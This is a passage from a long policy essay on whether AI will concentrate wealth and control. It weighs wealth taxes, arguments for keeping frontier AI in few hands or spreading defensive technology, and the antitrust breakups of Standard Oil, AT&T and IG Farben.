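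The plan has little prospect of becoming law soon. A tax-justice writer at Tax Research UK (2026) objects that it assumes away the political, legal and administrative obstacles and relies on cooperation between governments that often cannot agree on much simpler things. Rapley (2026) quotes the blogger Noah Smith calling the report "total nonsense", but argues that the world is already moving in its direction, as working weeks shorten and poorer countries catch up.

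The Global Justice Project's researchers expect fierce opposition, and not only from the very rich. In their projections, 96% of Europeans would have more money if today's inequality continued than under the plan, because the plan also involves shorter working hours and less consumption. When the researchers also put a value on free time and a cooler planet, they find that 83% of Europeans would be better off under the plan. Its popularity therefore depends heavily on how much people value those two benefits.

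### If machines did all the work

Trammell and Patel support Piketty's tax but think he was probably wrong about the past. In their view, the accumulation of capital has mostly limited its own effect on inequality. Additional capital is worth less when there are too few workers to use it, as a third hammer is to a worker with two hands. So when capital grows faster than the number of workers, the return on capital falls and workers become more valuable, which raises their wages.

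The elasticity of substitution measures how readily companies replace workers with machines when the relative cost of the two changes. Adding capital increases the share of income that goes to owners of capital if the elasticity is above one, and reduces it if the elasticity is below one. Suppose owners receive a third of all income and capital per worker rises tenfold while technology stays the same. Their share falls to about 5% if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises to about 61% if it is 2.

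Most of the evidence suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. They also argue that if machines could already do without workers, better technology would have kept speeding up growth, but the richest economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries.

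This objection weakens Piketty's case less than it seems to, because he attributes the rise in owners' share of income in recent decades more to housing, energy and changes in bargaining power than to robots. The 30-year example also still holds, because one owner's wealth can grow faster than the others' even if capital's share of income stays the same. But the objection does limit the effect on incomes. As Trammell and Patel point out, two companies grow most of America's carrots, and this makes hardly anybody poorer.

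Full automation would remove that limit. Trammell and Patel use the term to mean that machines would be plentiful and could make every good and service, or a close substitute. Robots would stay useful as they multiplied because they would no longer need workers to operate them, and almost all income would go to the robots' owners. Trammell and Patel do not forecast when this will happen.

Income would then be about as unequal as wealth. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for company shares. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and many others own little besides a house, which would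 gain much less from automation than a factory would.

If everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level. If the rich saved more and earned more, it would keep rising, and people without capital would have no wages from which to save and catch up. Poor countries would also lose a way to catch up. They have grown quickly by importing machines for underused workers to operate, and that would no longer help once machines did not need workers.

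Trammell and Patel also expect the best investments to stay out of most people's reach. Young companies that grow very fast are usually private, so ordinary savers cannot buy their shares. A company whose value lies in secret technology has a reason to stay private, because outsiders find it hard to value and publishing the details would make it worth less. Small savers have to guess at its value because, unlike large investors, they cannot pay experts to examine it. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

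Founders and early employees now receive part of this growth, so new fortunes replace some of the old ones. If AI systems started the companies, people could no longer become wealthy this way. AI might also make companies easier to value, or pool many people's savings at low cost, which could narrow the gap in returns. Trammell and Patel suggest helping to narrow it by letting some banks invest deposits more freely and by making it easier for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public.

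### Why not tax spending instead?

The main alternative to a wealth tax is a tax on consumption, which does not penalise saving. Economists writing on VoxEU think it could be more powerful than a wealth tax, because a government could count political donations as consumption and tax both the donation and the spending it pays for. Piketty replies that consumption is hard to define for billionaires, who spend most of their money on influence, prestige and power. It is unclear, for example, whether a trip on a company jet counts.

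Trammell and Patel answered similar criticism in a January 2026 addition to their essay. They agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would be the most efficient choice in an economy where output depends only on the amount of capital, and that it could keep incomes from becoming too unequal. But they argue that ownership would keep concentrating until a few people held all the capital and the power that comes with it, and that only redistributing capital would keep it widely owned. If people did not care about wide ownership, the state might as well own all the capital and send everyone an equal payment.

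They admit that the tax would have a high economic cost. Today, growth in rich countries depends mainly on better technology, so a tax that reduces saving makes a country somewhat poorer but does not permanently slow its growth. After full automation, growth would come from building more machines, and less saving would mean slower growth for as long as the tax lasted. If capital earned 10% a year and owners reinvested all the returns, output would be 17 times as large after 30 years. With an annual 2% wealth tax, output would be only about 9.5 times as large if the recipients spent all the money. The loss would be smaller if they invested some of the money.

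Splitting up capital also has a cost. If large investors really do earn more per dollar, it is efficient for everyone to hand their savings to a few of them in return for a share of the gains. Trammell and Patel accept that progressive redistribution works against this. They start from the same advantage of size as Buterin, but they would redistribute large owners' wealth, whereas he would spread those owners' knowledge.

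### Would workers end up paying?

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise the owners' share of income but doubts that it would reach 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), he argues that the share could reach 100% only if machines replaced people so perfectly in every task that labour was worth nothing, or if capital grew without limit until wages hardly mattered beside it. In the example with an elasticity of 2, multiplying capital per worker by ten raised the owners' share to 61%. Multiplying it by a hundred would raise the share to 83%, and the share would approach 100% only if capital per worker never stopped growing.

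Albrecht thinks it probably would stop. Investors need a return that covers the falling value of their machines and rewards them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want another 3%, a new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Rapid progress makes machines better at replacing workers, but it also makes existing machines obsolete sooner.

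This weakens Trammell and Patel's prediction more than their case for redistribution. An economy in which owners received 80% of all income would still be far more unequal than the United States is today. Albrecht's argument about the tax is harder to answer. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will build fewer machines until the return rises enough to cover the tax. Workers with fewer machines produce less and earn less. A worldwide agreement could stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but it wouldn't stop them from saving less.

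In Albrecht's basic model, wages fall by at least as much as the tax raises, so giving workers all the revenue would not leave them better off. Mowshowitz replies that this argument doesn't apply once machines have replaced workers, because there would be no wages left to lose and payments would clearly help the people who received them. That answers Albrecht's objection for the period after machines have replaced workers, but not for the decades before it, which are Albrecht's main concern.

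A better reply for those decades is that Albrecht's model has only one kind of saver, whereas Zucman would tax about 3,000 people. Everyone else would save as before and could buy any assets the billionaires sold. Even the billionaires would still earn about 5.5% a year after tax, which is more than the 3–5% that Albrecht thinks savers require. Some investment might still be lost if billionaires are unusually good at choosing what to invest in. Piketty's 20% tax, however, would leave the largest owners with a loss of more than 10% a year, which would give them a strong reason to spend their money instead of investing it.

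### Who would collect the tax

Mowshowitz agrees that inequality would grow without limit if Trammell and Patel's assumptions held, but he finds the assumptions absurd. People would have to keep owning the capital, even though AI systems would manage it better. If the law let those systems own property, the ones built to maximise returns would end up with most of it. Governments would also have to protect property claims of any size, including claims to whole galaxies, while remaining strong enough to tax them.

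He also doubts that extreme inequality would be the main problem in such a world. He would happily accept a long and comfortable life while somebody else owned a galaxy, and he thinks a very small tax would be enough to give everybody that life. He takes more seriously the objection that rich people can turn their wealth into political power.

Mowshowitz criticises Trammell and Patel's other proposals too. They favour heavy taxes on large inheritances, because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves, so these taxes should do less to discourage saving. He replies that the very rich might not die if AI cured ageing. They also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth, which he thinks would cause enormous waste. He supports their proposal to tax land and other natural resources, but only as a way to raise money.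 Trammell and Patel agree that this tax would not be enough, because natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

Mowshowitz's most important objection concerns enforcement. Voters can make rich people pay taxes partly because the economy needs voters' work and the army needs them as soldiers. If machines did both jobs, owners might refuse to pay. Trammell and Patel instead expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts, since governments would no longer need to let people keep large rewards for hard work. They also argue that people could keep some power through their ability to cause damage, even if nobody needed their work. Mowshowitz expects that power to disappear as well.

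If he is right, governments would have to introduce the tax while voters could still enforce it, and so before the full automation that Trammell and Patel use to justify it. But Mowshowitz opposes an early tax too, because he expects wealth taxes today to drive away the people who would pay them.

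## The case for keeping powerful technology in few hands

Buterin and Piketty both treat concentration as the problem but disagree about what to spread. Other people think that spreading a powerful technology can be a mistake. Some doubt that anyone would pay for inventions that everyone could copy, and some object to the waste of building the same costly system several times. The most worried think that a few technologies could be so destructive that one bad user among millions would be enough to cause a disaster.

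### Profit as the reward for inventing

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter made the economic case in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought that the most important competition comes from new products and methods, not lower prices, and that large firms with some market power are well placed to supply it. Research costs money long before it earns any, and a firm in a perfectly competitive market has no spare profit to fund it. The firm also has little reason to do research if rivals can immediately copy the results. If they copied a drug that took $1 billion to develop, they would push the price down to the cost of making the pills, and the firm would never recover the $1 billion.

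In the growth model of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, firms pay for research because a successful inventor earns monopoly profits until the next inventor takes them away. A rule that forces a company to share what it has just invented would reduce that reward and probably lead to fewer inventions later.

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out a weakness in Schumpeter's argument. A monopolist that earns $100 million a year from an old product, and would earn $150 million from a better one, gains only $50 million by inventing it. A newcomer that took over the market would gain the full $150 million. In a 2005 study of British firms, Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Schumpeter's argument therefore seems to hold mainly where competition is already fierce, and it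 supports a temporary lead more than lasting control.

AI developers do not seem to need a long lead to make money. Closed models earn nearly all the revenue even though the best open-weight ones are only a few months behind. A duty to publish a model after a year might therefore reduce investment only slightly, while a duty to publish it at once might reduce it a lot. In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold asks Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to back a law that would make companies release the weights of any model they offer to the public, because he thinks it would slow the AI race. Gold seems to accept Schumpeter's premise that companies invest less in innovation when rivals can quickly copy them, but he wants the slowdown that Schumpeter feared.

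### Paying only once

Some systems cost so much to build and so little to extend to one more user that a single supplier can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. Economists call this a natural monopoly, and water pipes are the usual example. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any time, has some of the same features. Suppose a model costs $10 billion a year to develop and $20 a year to run for each customer, and there are 500 million customers. One developer could cover its costs by charging each customer $40 a year. Four developers, each with its own model and a quarter of the customers, would have to charge $100.

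The saving shrinks as the market grows. With 5 billion customers, the prices would be $22 and $28. But development costs are growing too. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Copies can be much cheaper than originals, though. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model for only $6 million, excluding earlier experiments.

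Governments have traditionally allowed natural monopolies but imposed duties on them, because a monopolist has no reason to pass its savings on to customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he sees a future where "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". Sitaraman (2026) quotes him in *AI as a Public Utility* and says that lawmakers would still have to decide which layers of the industry to regulate and which tools of utility law suit each one. A broader proposal, a bill from Democratic member of Congress Pramila Jayapal, would require every AI company to hold a public charter to operate in the United States, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* (2026).

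Utility duties can give everyone access at a fair price, but they spread very little control. A household can demand electricity from the local supplier but has no say in how the supplier designs a power station.

### One bad user

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the safety argument its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

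Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, a technology that does harm without destroying civilization, because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In his scenario, physicists would have rediscovered the secret however hard governments tried to hide it. Extortionists, and people who just wanted to see what would happen, would have destroyed many cities.

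Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

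He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual. If exactly one in a million did, and people got access to the technology at random, the risk would depend on how many people had it, as follows.

| People with access | Chance that at least one would use it destructively |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | more than 99.99% |

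Cutting access from ten million people to five million would still leave a more than 99% chance of misuse, so modest restrictions would achieve almost nothing. Limiting the technology to a few thousand people would reduce that chance greatly, and screening them would reduce it further. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine.

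The argument depends on the claim that a particular technology is this dangerous. Most are not, and whether AI models are getting close has to be judged from the evidence on released models. Even for a black ball, restricting access may not be enough. Bostrom also describes a "safe first strike" technology, which gives whoever attacks first such an advantage that a handful of rival states could cause the disaster without any terrorist involvement. He thinks the world would then need effective global governance.

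When the materials for a weapon are everywhere, as with his imaginary bomb, he thinks only very intensive surveillance could protect people. He pictures everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that AI systems monitor. He admits that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He does not judge whether the protection would be worth these risks.

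### Licences, or one project

For now, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes the much milder step of regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Approved outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release, and developers would have to guard their model weights against theft. Amodei does not ask for a limit on the number of developers, but his rules would be hard to reconcile with publishing the weights of the most powerful models, because nobody can reverse an open-weight release.

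The heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI also want outside testing before release and a single, US-led body that can restrict access to dangerous models, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposed evaluator, unlike Anthropic's, could not block a release, and that policymakers have yet to build most of the institutions OpenAI's plan relies on. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

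Three left-wing members of Congress, Bernie Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Greg Casar, would go much further with their Ban Superintelligence Act. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that companies would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI, which the department would define. The department would have complete access to their computers and buildings, and the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.

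Forethought tentatively prefers a single international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and eight other founding countries would hold 15%. Members would ban training frontier models outside the project. Countries that stayed out but obeyed the ban would receive some equity and cheap, restricted access to the models.

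The United States could decide most matters alone, but a major decision, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The voting rule could prove weak, because companies could buy up to 23% of the equity but could not vote. If they bought the full 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold at least 52 of the 77 votes, just over two-thirds. The founders' rule would then be the real safeguard, since the United States would need the agreement of five of the other eight founders. Those founders could also shut down the project's data centres with kill switches.

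The model for joint international control of a powerful technology is Intelsat, an international organisation that governments founded to build and own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats it as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value. It is weaker evidence that they can restrain the strongest country among them, because no country could have used Intelsat's satellites to dominate the others.

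Bostrom now favours a less centralised plan. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting one or more companies build AGI under government rules and encouraging people around the world to buy their shares. Some critics doubt that governments would leave such companies in private hands. Bostrom replies in a LessWrong post, *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Criticisms*, that the plan is a feasible stopgap and should be compared with a new Manhattan Project or no plan at all.

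These proposals would spread income but keep control where it is, almost the reverse of what Buterin proposes. Under Bostrom's plan, a teacher in Kenya could own shares in an AI developer and have almost no say over its models. This resembles Trammell and Patel's point that it can be efficient for savers to give their money to a few large investors. Amodei suggests that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income. A wealth tax would therefore suit this camp better than it would suit Buterin.

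### Supervisors and the firms they supervise

Licensing leaves a regulator with fewer companies to watch, but it may also make each of them richer and harder to refuse. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, say that AI companies and their supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 American elections. The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

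The FAA's record is mixed. It let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the plane for 20 months. It had real legal power over a very large company, but it had relied on that company's engineers to tell it when to use that power. AI regulators would probably face the same difficulty, because the people who best understand the newest models work for the companies that make them.

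Regulators don't have to be as rich as the companies they oversee if the questions they must answer are simple. Checking whether a company has a permit is fairly easy, but checking whether a model has a dangerous ability that its developer missed is much harder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, will help. Anthropic has voluntarily started working with some, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants.

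According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's latest plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Exempting models below a certain threshold partly answers his objection, but thresholds quickly become outdated. Buterin gives the example of a failed California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek's V3 would have fallen far below that threshold, and developers have since shifted some of their spending from training models to running them.

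### Does one developer race less than several?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that commercial competition can become a race to the bottom on safety, and Karpf agrees on this point. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. A company that did this alone would lose two or three months of the roughly four-month lead that closed models have over the best open ones, and its closest closed rivals are probably less than four months behind. This is why he wants a law. An agreement between competitors to slow down would also look like a cartel unless the government required or approved it.

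A single project could pause without losing its lead to a domestic rival, which is Forethought's main reason for wanting one. It would still have rivals abroad, and Forethought accepts that a project without China could lead to racing or even conflict.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. As Bostrom recounts, many of its scientists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the American one, and the United States did not use its monopoly in those years to reach an agreement on international control.

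A single project would also have much more power to abuse. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which AI improves so fast that the first project to build AGI decides what happens to the whole world. It could choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

### Defence that everyone can use

In a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8% or 9%. But he thought putting all power into one organisation would create a Big Brother nobody could escape. His alternative is d/acc, short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Societies would speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and would choose those that work without a central authority.

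*d/acc* describes an imagined pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring finds most new viruses early, cheap devices detect them in the air, and any modern hospital can make a vaccine from published instructions. Enough people wear a mask or stay at home when a test tells them to, and the outbreak ends without compulsion.

In a hypothetical outbreak, suppose each infected person would infect three others. If air filtering halves that number and masks and tests cut the rest by 40%, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. If an attacker designed a virus that would otherwise spread from each person to six others, the same measures would reduce that to only 1.8 and the outbreak would keep growing. Defences therefore have to improve about as fast as attacks, and reach most of the population before an attack does.

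Buterin also thinks the risk often comes from central authorities themselves. He suggests that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, and he expects that militaries, which safety laws usually exempt, are the most likely to cause an AI disaster. This is a good objection to licensing private companies while leaving the state unregulated, but it does not address the threat of a lone attacker, which is Bostrom's main concern.

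Bostrom also favours speeding up protective technology, but says this cannot solve the problem where defence stays much harder than attack. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises the same possibility and adds that a large group can build anything a small group can, and more. Anyone can put a solar panel on a roof, for example, but only a large organisation can manufacture one. Open defensive tools might therefore still depend on a few producers, much as open AI models depend on a few chipmakers.

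Buterin himself finds timing the most compelling objection. Air filters and secure software take years to spread, and superintelligent AI might arrive sooner. In the 2024 interview he also worried that a sudden technical leap could let whoever made it take over everything before open defences could catch up.

His first response is to extend legal liability to the users of AI and the companies that develop and offer it, and perhaps to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give those owners a strong reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one without military ties, all signed an approval every week. The same signatures would keep every chip running, so the bodies could not favour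 one country or company. But they would have to be willing to stop everyone at once, and governments would have to make chip manufacturers build in the lock, which would take much of the international cooperation that Bostrom says the world lacks.

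## Does breaking up a company spread control? Standard Oil, AT&T and IG Farben

Breakups have a much longer record than any plan for governing AI, and some of the companies governments split were as dominant in their day as the largest technology companies are now. But after a breakup, the owners usually still own everything they had before.

A breakup usually gives each shareholder the same fraction of every new company that they held in the old one. Someone who owns 25% of a $100 billion company has a stake worth $25 billion. If a court splits the company into five, that person owns 25% of each piece, and the stake is still worth $25 billion if the five are together worth $100 billion. If investors value the five at $150 billion, the stake rises to $37.5 billion.

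The combined value of the pieces might rise after a breakup because smaller companies are easier to run, or because investors can see more clearly what each one earns. But a monopoly's shares are valuable partly because it can overcharge its customers, so a breakup that brought real competition should lower that value if nothing else changed. A jump in share prices after a breakup may mean that investors expect little new competition.

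The shareholder's votes carry over too, at 25% in each new company. But each company has its own directors, staff and patents, and its managers can buy from a new supplier or undercut its former sister companies. Control therefore spreads much more among managers than among owners, and the managers may choose not to compete.

### Standard Oil and the Rockefellers

Standard Oil kept rivals out largely by controlling transport. It signed exclusive contracts with railways and owned pipelines, so other refiners had trouble moving their oil. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?* (Crandall and Winston, 2003), a sceptical review of antitrust cases, gives the figure as 38.

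The order barred any single entity from controlling the new companies, but it did not stop the same people from owning shares in all of them. John D. Rockefeller, who founded Standard Oil, held about a quarter of its shares, so he received about a quarter of each successor. Ron Chernow's biography *Titan* (1998) puts Rockefeller's fortune at roughly $300 million in 1911 and $900 million in 1913.

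The breakup did not cause all of that gain, because cars were spreading quickly and petrol, once a by-product of making kerosene for lamps, was becoming the industry's main product. But the breakup did not shrink the fortune. Crandall and Winston cite a 1977 study by Malcolm Burns, who concluded that investors regarded the court's order as "benign".

They also say that the breakup did not dilute the Rockefeller family's control. That is probably too strong for the long run. In 1929 Rockefeller's son removed the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, Robert Stewart, over his part in the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. By then the family owned only around 15% of that company, and it had to win over other shareholders in a public contest for votes. The family still had great influence 18 years after the breakup, but it no longer had outright control.

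Many of the successors sold in different groups of states, so at first they competed for few of the same customers. Most of the new competition came from outsiders such as Gulf Oil and the Texas Company, which had grown up around new oilfields. Standard Oil's share of American refining capacity had already fallen from 82% in 1899 to 64% in 1911. By 1920 the successors together had 50% of refined products. The two measures differ slightly, but the share fell by about one and a half percentage points a year both before and after the breakup.

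Crandall and Winston also compared crude oil prices before and after 1911, allowing for the growth of the economy, car ownership and electricity production, and found no significant change. This is weak evidence against the breakup. Standard Oil bought crude oil, so ending its power over producers should have raised the price. They did estimate a rise, but it was too uncertain to mean much. The prices drivers and households paid would have been a better test.

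Watzinger and Schnitzer studied inventions instead, comparing patents in oil-related fields with patents in neighbouring fields. They found that patenting in the oil-related fields grew by about 15% more after the breakup. Because early patent records often lack titles and owners' names, they counted a field as oil-related if a patent from the 1930s had "oil" in its title or its owner's name. This method could favour fields that grew for other reasons, such as the spread of the car.

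The successors eventually began to merge. The two largest, which had become Exxon and Mobil, combined in 1999, 88 years after the breakup. BP bought three others, Atlantic Richfield and the former Standard Oil companies of Ohio and Indiana. These mergers did not restore the old monopoly, because by then the industry was global and governments owned most of the world's oil reserves.

### AT&T and the seven regional companies

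Before its breakup, AT&T's Bell System had more than a million employees. It provided over 85% of America's local telephone service and about the same share of its long-distance service, and made 82% of the country's telephone equipment. Its power came from the local lines, because a rival long-distance company or equipment maker could reach customers only if AT&T connected it. The Justice Department sued in 1974 because AT&T kept refusing to connect rivals.

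In January 1982 AT&T agreed to a consent decree under which seven new regional companies, known as the Baby Bells, took over its local telephone service on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept the long-distance business, the equipment maker Western Electric and its research arm, Bell Laboratories. The decree also required the regional companies to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines and barred them from making telephone equipment.

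Rival equipment makers quickly won business from Western Electric. The Bell companies bought 92% of their equipment from it in 1982 but only 58% in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. Long-distance prices fell, while local bills rose because regulators stopped making long-distance callers subsidise them.

Crandall and Winston credit the fall in long-distance prices to the equal-access rule alone. Canada introduced the same rule in 1993 without splitting Bell Canada, and long-distance competition then grew faster there than in the United States. This is a strong argument about long-distance calls, but it does not explain the change in equipment buying. A local company that belonged to AT&T would still have had a reason to buy from Western Electric, even if it connected rival carriers' calls on equal terms.

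The American regulator was also unwilling to impose equal access. Crandall and Winston themselves say that the Federal Communications Commission was trying to keep AT&T's rival MCI out of ordinary long-distance service when the lawsuit began. Watzinger and Schnitzer say that officials had tried conduct remedies for decades, including a 1956 settlement that opened AT&T's patents to other companies. The breakup may have been more drastic than necessary to get an access rule, but nobody had managed to get one by gentler means. It also removed the local companies' reason to sabotage the rule, a problem that Doctorow's story of the Massachusetts carmakers illustrates.

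### What happened to inventions after 1982

Watzinger and Schnitzer's main study covers patents by inventors living in the United States. They counted a narrow group of technologies as exposed to the breakup if the Bell System had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They compared 232 exposed groups with 6,144 groups from the same broader fields in which Bell had done little or nothing. Patenting followed nearly the same path in both sets from 1970 until the settlement, and then rose in the exposed groups relative to the others.

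From 1982 to 1990, patenting in the exposed technologies was 19% higher than expected from the comparison (margin of error 7% to 31%). This was about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents by American inventors. Companies outside the Bell System produced the whole increase. Firms that had patented before accounted for 63% of it, and newcomers for the rest. The inventions also covered a wider range of approaches and cited Bell's earlier patents less often.

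Bell's own patenting fell by about 107 patents a year, or 24%, compared with a blend of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched its earlier record. The patents that later inventors cited most became more common at Bell. The estimate of Bell's decline is less certain than the main result because IBM makes up half of the blend. The government dropped its lawsuit against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement, and if this led IBM to invent and patent more, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline.

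Companies facing more competition might also file more patents to protect themselves without inventing more. But research spending at telecommunications firms outside the Bell System rose from about 4% of sales to 6% after the settlement, which suggests they were doing more research. Leaving out software and data patents, which were growing rapidly anyway, lowers the effect only to 16%. However, digital technology would have changed the telephone industry in those years even without a breakup, and comparisons with neighbouring fields can't fully remove that influence.

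An older episode supports their explanation. A Bell engineer developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared people would make fewer calls if their conversations might be recorded. The episode illustrates the weakness Arrow saw in Schumpeter's argument.

The AT&T case is poor evidence about great fortunes, because AT&T had no dominant shareholder like Rockefeller. About three million people owned its shares, and they received stock in all seven regional companies while keeping their AT&T stock. Watzinger and Schnitzer did not study who gained and lost money, but they note that foreign manufacturers took a larger share of the American market. The United States had a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 and a $2.6 billion deficit by 1988.

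Within 23 years of the breakup, mergers had reduced the seven regional companies to three. A 1996 law replaced the decree and gave the regional companies a way to sell long-distance service. One of them, Southwestern Bell, renamed itself SBC and bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. It bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, then bought BellSouth in 2006. Bell Atlantic merged with NYNEX and became Verizon, and a smaller telephone company bought US West.

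But the merged companies did not recover the old monopoly. Customers could now also reach each other through mobile networks, cable and the internet, and the equipment business, which AT&T had spun off as Lucent in 1996, never rejoined the local networks. The separation lasted longest in equipment, where the regional companies had stopped buying mainly from their former sister company.

### IG Farben and the occupation zones

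IG Farben's breakup came closer to creating several similar companies, whereas AT&T's separated different stages of one business. IG Farben, a German chemical company formed in a 1925 merger of several firms, accounted for 5.8% of all patents by German inventors and up to 16.5% of those in chemistry. It was essential to the Nazi war effort, used slave labour and built a plant near Auschwitz. One of its subsidiaries supplied the Zyklon B that the Nazis used to murder more than a million people.

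The Allies seized IG Farben in 1945 and eventually split its western part into BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and about a dozen smaller businesses, largely along the borders of the French, British and American occupation zones. They wanted to reduce Germany's capacity for war and did not target the company because of competition in particular chemicals. This makes the breakup useful to economists, and Poege (2022), in *Competition and Innovation*, used it to test whether dividing a large company leads to more invention.

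Even in the IG Farben breakup, western shareholders kept their proportional stakes, because each received stock in every successor. The successors also got free licences to IG Farben's patents. Owners lost their property only in the Soviet zone, where the state confiscated the factories, a step that a breakup does not require.

Poege used patents from 1925 to 1939 and the places where their inventors lived to work out which successor would have owned each one. He then calculated how much the split would have reduced concentration in each of 135 chemical fields. He measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. One company with 60% of the patents adds 3,600 points to the index, while three with 20% each add 1,200 in total.

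| Field | IG Farben's share of patents, 1925–1939 | Concentration with IG Farben whole | Concentration with IG Farben split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo-based dyes | 76% | 5,910 | 1,582 |
| Synthetic plastics | 51% | 2,647 | 869 |
| Pesticides | 31% | 1,078 | 380 |
| Drug development | 15% | 253 | 107 |

Before the war, patenting followed similar trends in the fields where IG Farben was strong and those where it was weak. After 1952, it grew much faster in the fields where the breakup had reduced concentration most. A field whose concentration index fell by 200 points gained 77% more patents, adjusted for quality, than a field with no change, or about 36 more patents a year.

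That effect is very large, and one reason to doubt it is that IG Farben may have invested most in the most promising fields, which would have grown anyway. Poege therefore repeated the test using only the way the split divided IG Farben's own patents, ignoring how large the company was in each field. In this test, a typical difference between fields raised patenting by about 20%. The direction of the result stayed the same, including after adjustments for bomb damage, factory dismantling and the division of Germany.

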